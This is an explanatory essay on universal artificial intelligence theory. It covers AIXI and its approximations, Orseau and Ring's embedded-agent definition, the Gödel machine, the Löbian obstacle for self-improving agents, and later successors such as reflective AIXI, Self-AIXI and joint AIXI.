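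A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same memory. If it pressed left at step two with a blank memory, it presses left again at step three and gets 0. Its memory is then blank again, so it presses left forever and its average reward is 0. An agent that flips a fair coin switches buttons half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2.

Greater intelligence cannot help the deterministic agent, because it faces the same situation every time. A program that generates random-looking numbers would not help either if it restarted from the same memory, since it would produce the same number again. AIXI avoids this problem in the standard framework because its history grows at every step, so no situation repeats. The theorem shows only that such worlds exist, though Orseau and Ring suggest that ours may be one where an agent sometimes needs to act at random.

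To choose an action, an agent that knows its memory may be false must consider every past that could have led to its present memory. Those pasts include its own earlier choices, which depended on what it expected to do later, so the calculation never ends. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length. They concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

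### Space-time embedded intelligence

In all of these models, a separate computer still runs the agent. Orseau and Ring removed it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Their definition starts with a block of memory somewhere in the world. A designer fills it with a first policy, which is a string of at most *l* bits, and from then on the world alone determines what happens to it. The best agent is the string with the highest expected utility:

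π* = the string π₁ of at most *l* bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here π* is the best first policy, and πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t. The function ρ gives the probability of each next content, given everything before it. The utility function u now applies to the sequence of contents so far, and γₜ weights the utility at step t so that the total stays finite. V is the expected weighted utility from that point on.

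AIXI chooses the best action at every step. In this equation the only choice is the first string, and everything after it is an average over what the world might do. Orseau and Ring accept that, in this picture, only whoever writes the first policy makes a genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the world too. The equation needs no time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The first policy's length is limited to *l* because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long, but later contents can be any length.

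Their example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules, such as John Conway's Game of Life. The first policy sets the cells in a small square. Part of the square is a pattern called the "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy it. Suppose the chance of a hit is 10% at each step. A bare heart would last 10 steps on average, while a heart with a shield that absorbs the first hit would last 20. If these were the only two designs that fit in the square, the definition would select the shielded heart. With more space, the best pattern might have to detect and dodge gliders. The pattern does not need to represent the goal of survival, and it may drift away from its original cells or become hard to distinguish from its surroundings.

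Orseau and Ring's definition also covers a problem that the standard framework cannot express. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) describes an agent that may take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. The result depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. The definition can account for this because the calculation and its heat are both events in the world.

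### Objections to the definition

Some critics told Orseau that the definition is too general. They argued that if any block of bits counts as an agent, the theory loses what makes something an agent, which is that it deals with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that a framework of inputs and outputs also lets a stone count as an agent, one that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. He added that a future AGI might copy itself or split into parts across many computers and robots, which would make it hard to pick out a single agent with one set of inputs and outputs.

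The second answer is better because it describes a case in which the standard framework fails. The first shows only that both frameworks allow trivial agents. If no gliders ever arrive, a bare heart that does nothing is as good as any other design, so a stone may be optimal under the definition. The definition identifies the best thing to put in a particular world, and that thing need not be intelligent.

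Other critics said the framework would be too hard to use. Orseau replied that he and Ring had wanted a framework closer to reality, not one with easy proofs and algorithms: "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He admitted that the framework probably mattered little for applied machine learning. He and Ring had also acknowledged an advantage of Stuart Russell's earlier theory of bounded optimality, which is about finding the best program that a given machine can run. Russell's theory keeps actions and observations separate, which makes it easier to reason about what the agent does.

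Soares, then at MIRI, objected that the definition assumes what most needs explaining. To use it, designers must supply ρ, which already contains their beliefs about the world. He wanted to know how an agent could form such beliefs from inside the world, a question that is hard even to state. Suppose an agent considers only worlds that need at most a million computing steps per turn. If checking them all takes the agent more than a million steps, its own world needs more than a million too, and the agent assigns zero probability to the world it is in. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids this problem by evaluating every candidate from the outside. They had admitted that they had little insight into ρ, and hoped the framework would help show what people need to learn about it.

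In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) said that Orseau and Ring's definition seemed to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubted its value as a theory of intelligence because it assumed so little. They preferred to modify AIXI. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also models a world that computes the agent, but it describes the agent by its inputs and outputs, a structure that Orseau and Ring had given up.

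The disagreement is about whether stating a problem accurately counts as progress if the statement doesn't help anyone solve it. Shannon's method for perfect chess was unusable as it stood, but programmers could approximate it by searching part of the tree and estimating the rest. AIXI's equation separates learning about the world from planning in it, and researchers can try to approximate each part. The space-time equation has no such division. Even if *l* is only 1,000 bits, there are more than 10^301 possible first policies, and the equation provides no starting point for searching them. Orseau thought it would at least remind researchers how much the real world differs from textbook simplifications. His and Ring's more specific results, on survival agents and the need for random choice, came from models that kept actions and observations and exposed only part of the agent to the world.

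## AIXI as a route to general intelligence, and its rivals

Orseau recommended AIXI as the place to start, although he had argued that its framework wrongly places the agent outside the world. In MIRI's interview he called approximating AIXI a "very plausible" way toward real-world AGI. He also valued the definition itself, because it is short yet covers prediction, planning, exploration and the pursuit of goals for an agent that keeps learning through a single life. He thought people underrate such definitions because they assume that ideas that are easy to read were also easy to discover.

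According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent can still earn more in a particular environment. In the earlier two-button example, the agent that looks one step ahead presses left and gets 0.4, even if it is in environment Q, where pressing right would give 1. Pressing left is still optimal by this standard. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior.

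### Does the agent need a model of the world?

AIXI is model-based, meaning it learns to predict what its actions will cause and plans with those predictions. A model-free agent learns only how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q-learning is the standard model-free method. If someone blocks a corridor in a maze, a model-based agent that sees the change can plan a new route at once, while a model-free agent may have to find one by trial and error. Orseau mentioned the complaint that model-free methods are "blind", because they know what to do without learning about their environment. He wanted to go further than AIXI, with an agent that learns how to model its world.

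In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) described the first universal agent that is not model-based. Their agent, AIQI, considers a large class of rules for predicting its future reward from its history and next action, and gives more weight to rules that have predicted well. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally takes a random one. They proved that, with suitable settings, its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if the class includes the correct rule. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for small margins.

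AIXI still has the advantage that it can learn to act well from another agent's history whenever any agent could. AIQI may fail at this because it learns how well each action turns out when the other agent makes the later choices. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, so it will eventually try any fatal action that remains available. Even so, Kim and Lee removed one reason for thinking that a general agent must follow AIXI's design.

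### The Monte Carlo approximation

Muehlhauser mentioned the program MC-AIXI in his question about AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues had presented it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They replaced each half of AIXI's calculation with a method that a workstation could run.

The first half is planning. In one test, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze, with four possible moves and 16 possible readings of the walls around it. That makes 64 combinations per step and 64^8, or about 280 trillion, over eight steps. Before each move, the program sampled only 500 possible futures and built a search tree from them, concentrating on the most promising branches.

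The second half is learning, where AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, while MC-AIXI considers only rules that predict the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits, usually 96. MC-AIXI gives more weight to the simpler rules. This is enough to predict a rock-paper-scissors opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it, since MC-AIXI needs to remember only the last round.

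Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems. It matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners wherever they made the comparison, and it came close to optimal play on the eight problems with a known best strategy. The resources it needed varied widely:

| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Finding gold while avoiding a tiger, with an extra step of standing up | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
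| Three-card poker | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth and largest problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 underlying states, in which the program could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

The results show that one program can learn quite different games without being told the rules, but Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to be useful later. MC-AIXI looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for much information to become useful, so it had to explore by acting at random, at least 90% of the time at the start of training. In late 2025, *The World Is Bigger!* still described practical approximations of AIXI as "a key area of interest".

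### Orseau's doubts about the rivals

Orseau wanted a proof of convergence, or of some other important property, before he would trust a design to run for long. He had no such basis for trusting cognitive architectures such as SOAR, and found it hard to say whether one would still work correctly on its own after several decades.

MC-AIXI does only somewhat better by this standard. Veness and colleagues argued that its average reward approaches the best possible, but only in worlds with fixed rules and limited memory, where no early action rules out any later experience. This condition excludes mistakes that can't be undone, and a machine that runs for decades will face some. They also admitted that the argument was not completely rigorous.

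The Gödel machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Orseau's first complaint was that Schmidhuber had not formalized it enough for anyone to say whether it works. His second was that it needs too much computation. He compared it with Levin search, an already impractical method that runs candidate programs until one produces the desired output. The Gödel machine goes through candidate statements instead, and for each one it must also search for a proof. Orseau estimated very roughly that this turns an exponential search into a double-exponential one. If the first takes 2^10 steps, about a thousand, the second could take 2^(2^10), a number with 309 digits.

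He suggested limiting the machine to proofs that simulate the next few steps in a model of the world, which are easy to check and certain to finish. But he pointed out that a machine searching for good actions by simulating a model looks much like an approximation of AIXI.

He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, because its researchers look for the most general methods that remain practical. He also thought that two other fields could lead to thinking machines if their researchers wanted them to: genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, and inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples.

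### An agent that must trust its successor

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares raised an objection to the Gödel machine that would remain even if finding proofs took no computation. They started from Orseau and Ring's view of the agent as part of the world, and cited the interview for the point that an AGI spread over many computers may have no single part that acts as the agent. AIXI assumes that its future self will choose well, but an agent that is part of the world must check, because its future self is another part of its environment.

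Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. If the suggestion were to become a new version with the same safeguard, a person would approve, reasoning that the new version will depart from its default only when it has a proof, and that whatever it proves is true.

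The agent can't take the last step. If its logic could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent logic of this strength. The agent therefore rejects even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had called this the "Löbian obstacle".

Adding the missing step as an axiom makes things worse. For example, an agent might want a button to be pressed and not care when. By default it presses the button now, for a utility of 1, but it can instead wait and leave its code unchanged. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that waiting is just as good, and waits. The next version is in the same position and also waits, so no version ever presses the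 button and the utility is 0.

Without the axiom, the agent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. In this case the obstacle prevents the endless delay, and any solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce that delay.

Fallenstein and Soares discussed two partial solutions. The first uses a ladder of logics, each able to prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can rewrite itself only seven times, moving down one rung each time. The second, which Fallenstein had found in 2013, uses an endless sequence of logics, each able to prove that the next is trustworthy. This permits unlimited rewrites, but the guarantee covers only claims that a condition holds at every time step, where a computer could check the condition one step at a time. An example of such a condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". The claim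 that someone will eventually press the button is not of this kind, because no finite period of waiting could refute it.

A further difficulty is that the Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. It can't do this because it can't rule out that its own logic is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine could approve any action, including, by luck, the best one.

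Fallenstein and Soares conceded that a real agent would not reason about the physical world in formal logic, though they expected it to use logic when it needed near certainty about its successor's code. Dropping proofs does not remove the problem of delay, because a system that Christiano and others designed to use probabilities was open to almost the same paradox. An agent could still rewrite itself based on test results, but it would lose the certainty that made the Gödel machine attractive.

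### Is approximation the only problem left?

Soares conceded to Orseau that if agents stood outside their worlds and only had to maximize a reward signal, AIXI would reduce the problem of general intelligence to one of approximation. But real agents are inside their worlds, and he argued that this leaves questions that a better approximation of AIXI would not answer.

One problem is defining what it means to consider an action. AIXI can feed each possible action into its hypotheses because its actions come from outside the environment. A deterministic program inside a deterministic world will take only one action. Supposing that it took another contradicts the rules of that world, and nobody had a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would have happened.

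Another question is how to state a goal. Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output observations, and nothing in such a program marks which part of it represents a carbon atom. The agent may also discover that the world does not contain atoms quite as its designers described them. The same question arises for Hibbard's agent, whose utility depends on its model of the world.

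### AIXI's successors

Some of the same MIRI researchers also worked on repairing AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced reflective AIXI, which, unlike AIXI, can model a world that contains another agent like itself. Their agent and its environments can all consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

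*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains how this avoids contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the chance is exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so its implications for self-improving agents are unclear.

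Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict its own behavior as well as the environment's. It picks the action that looks best if it then behaves as it expects to, rather than planning far ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that this approaches optimal behavior under an assumption they expected all reasonable versions of the agent to satisfy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves that expectation with a counterexample for any fixed planning depth. Kim and Lee then showed that adding occasional random actions brings Self-AIXI close to optimal without the assumption.

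Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct change, joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as one sequence produced by a single set of rules. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn even a very simple world that copies the agent's last action back as a reward. This happens because each hypothesis is now also weighted by how well it predicts the actions, so a hypothesis that is right about the world can lose weight if it predicts the actions poorly.

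The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that if the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. Whether this also works for random worlds is an open question.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote with researchers at Google in November 2025, describes agents that also predict their own actions. Their hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and this changes how they treat similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as coming from outside the world defects, while the embedded agent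 cooperates because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

The same reasoning can trap the agent. With some starting beliefs, it takes any departure from its usual behavior as a sign that it lives in a universe with little reward. It never departs, so it never finds out it was wrong. The theory also treats the agent's actions and inputs as an orderly sequence, which leaves out overheating hardware and forged memories.

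### The "bold" suggestion

Orseau said "let's get bold" and added deep recurrent neural networks, probably with some short-term memory, to the methods that might lead to thinking machines. This was closer to what happened than his main recommendation. Deep networks now lead the field, though most are transformers, which look back over stored text or other input, while recurrent networks pass a summary from step to step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares these networks to its own agents because both predict inputs and actions. But the networks learn by gradual adjustment on large sets of separate examples, while a universal agent updates exact probabilities over one unbroken history. Developers also usually refine the networks with model-free reinforcement learning, a kind of method Orseau had mentioned for its "blindness". It is an open question whether such training can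 approximate a universal agent's preference for simple explanations.

### What is an ideal agent for?

AIXI is useful as a route to AGI only if researchers can approximate it and keep the properties that made it attractive. MC-AIXI has working versions of prediction and planning but lacks most of AIXI's exploration and generality. Veness and colleagues compared AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice with unlimited computation and guides designers who can't compute that choice.

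Errors in AIXI can be found from its definition alone, without approximating it. Soares describes a button that takes away 1 unit of reward when pressed, gives 10 at the last step AIXI can foresee, and takes away 100 one step later. AIXI expects to gain 9 from each press but actually loses 91. It keeps pressing even after learning exactly how the button works, because the large loss always lies just beyond its horizon. Any planner with the same kind of horizon will share this fault.

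However, an ideal agent can expose only errors that its assumptions allow. AIXI's definition cannot reveal the difficulty of trusting a rewritten successor, because it assumes that the agent's later choices will follow the same rule. Fallenstein and Soares found that difficulty using a model that nobody would try to scale up into an AGI, and in doing so exposed a flaw in the Gödel machine that Orseau had missed when he criticized its vagueness and computational demands. An idealized model can therefore be useful even if it is not a design for a real machine. But Orseau also wanted confidence that a machine would keep working for decades, and that requires proofs about the program that actually runs.
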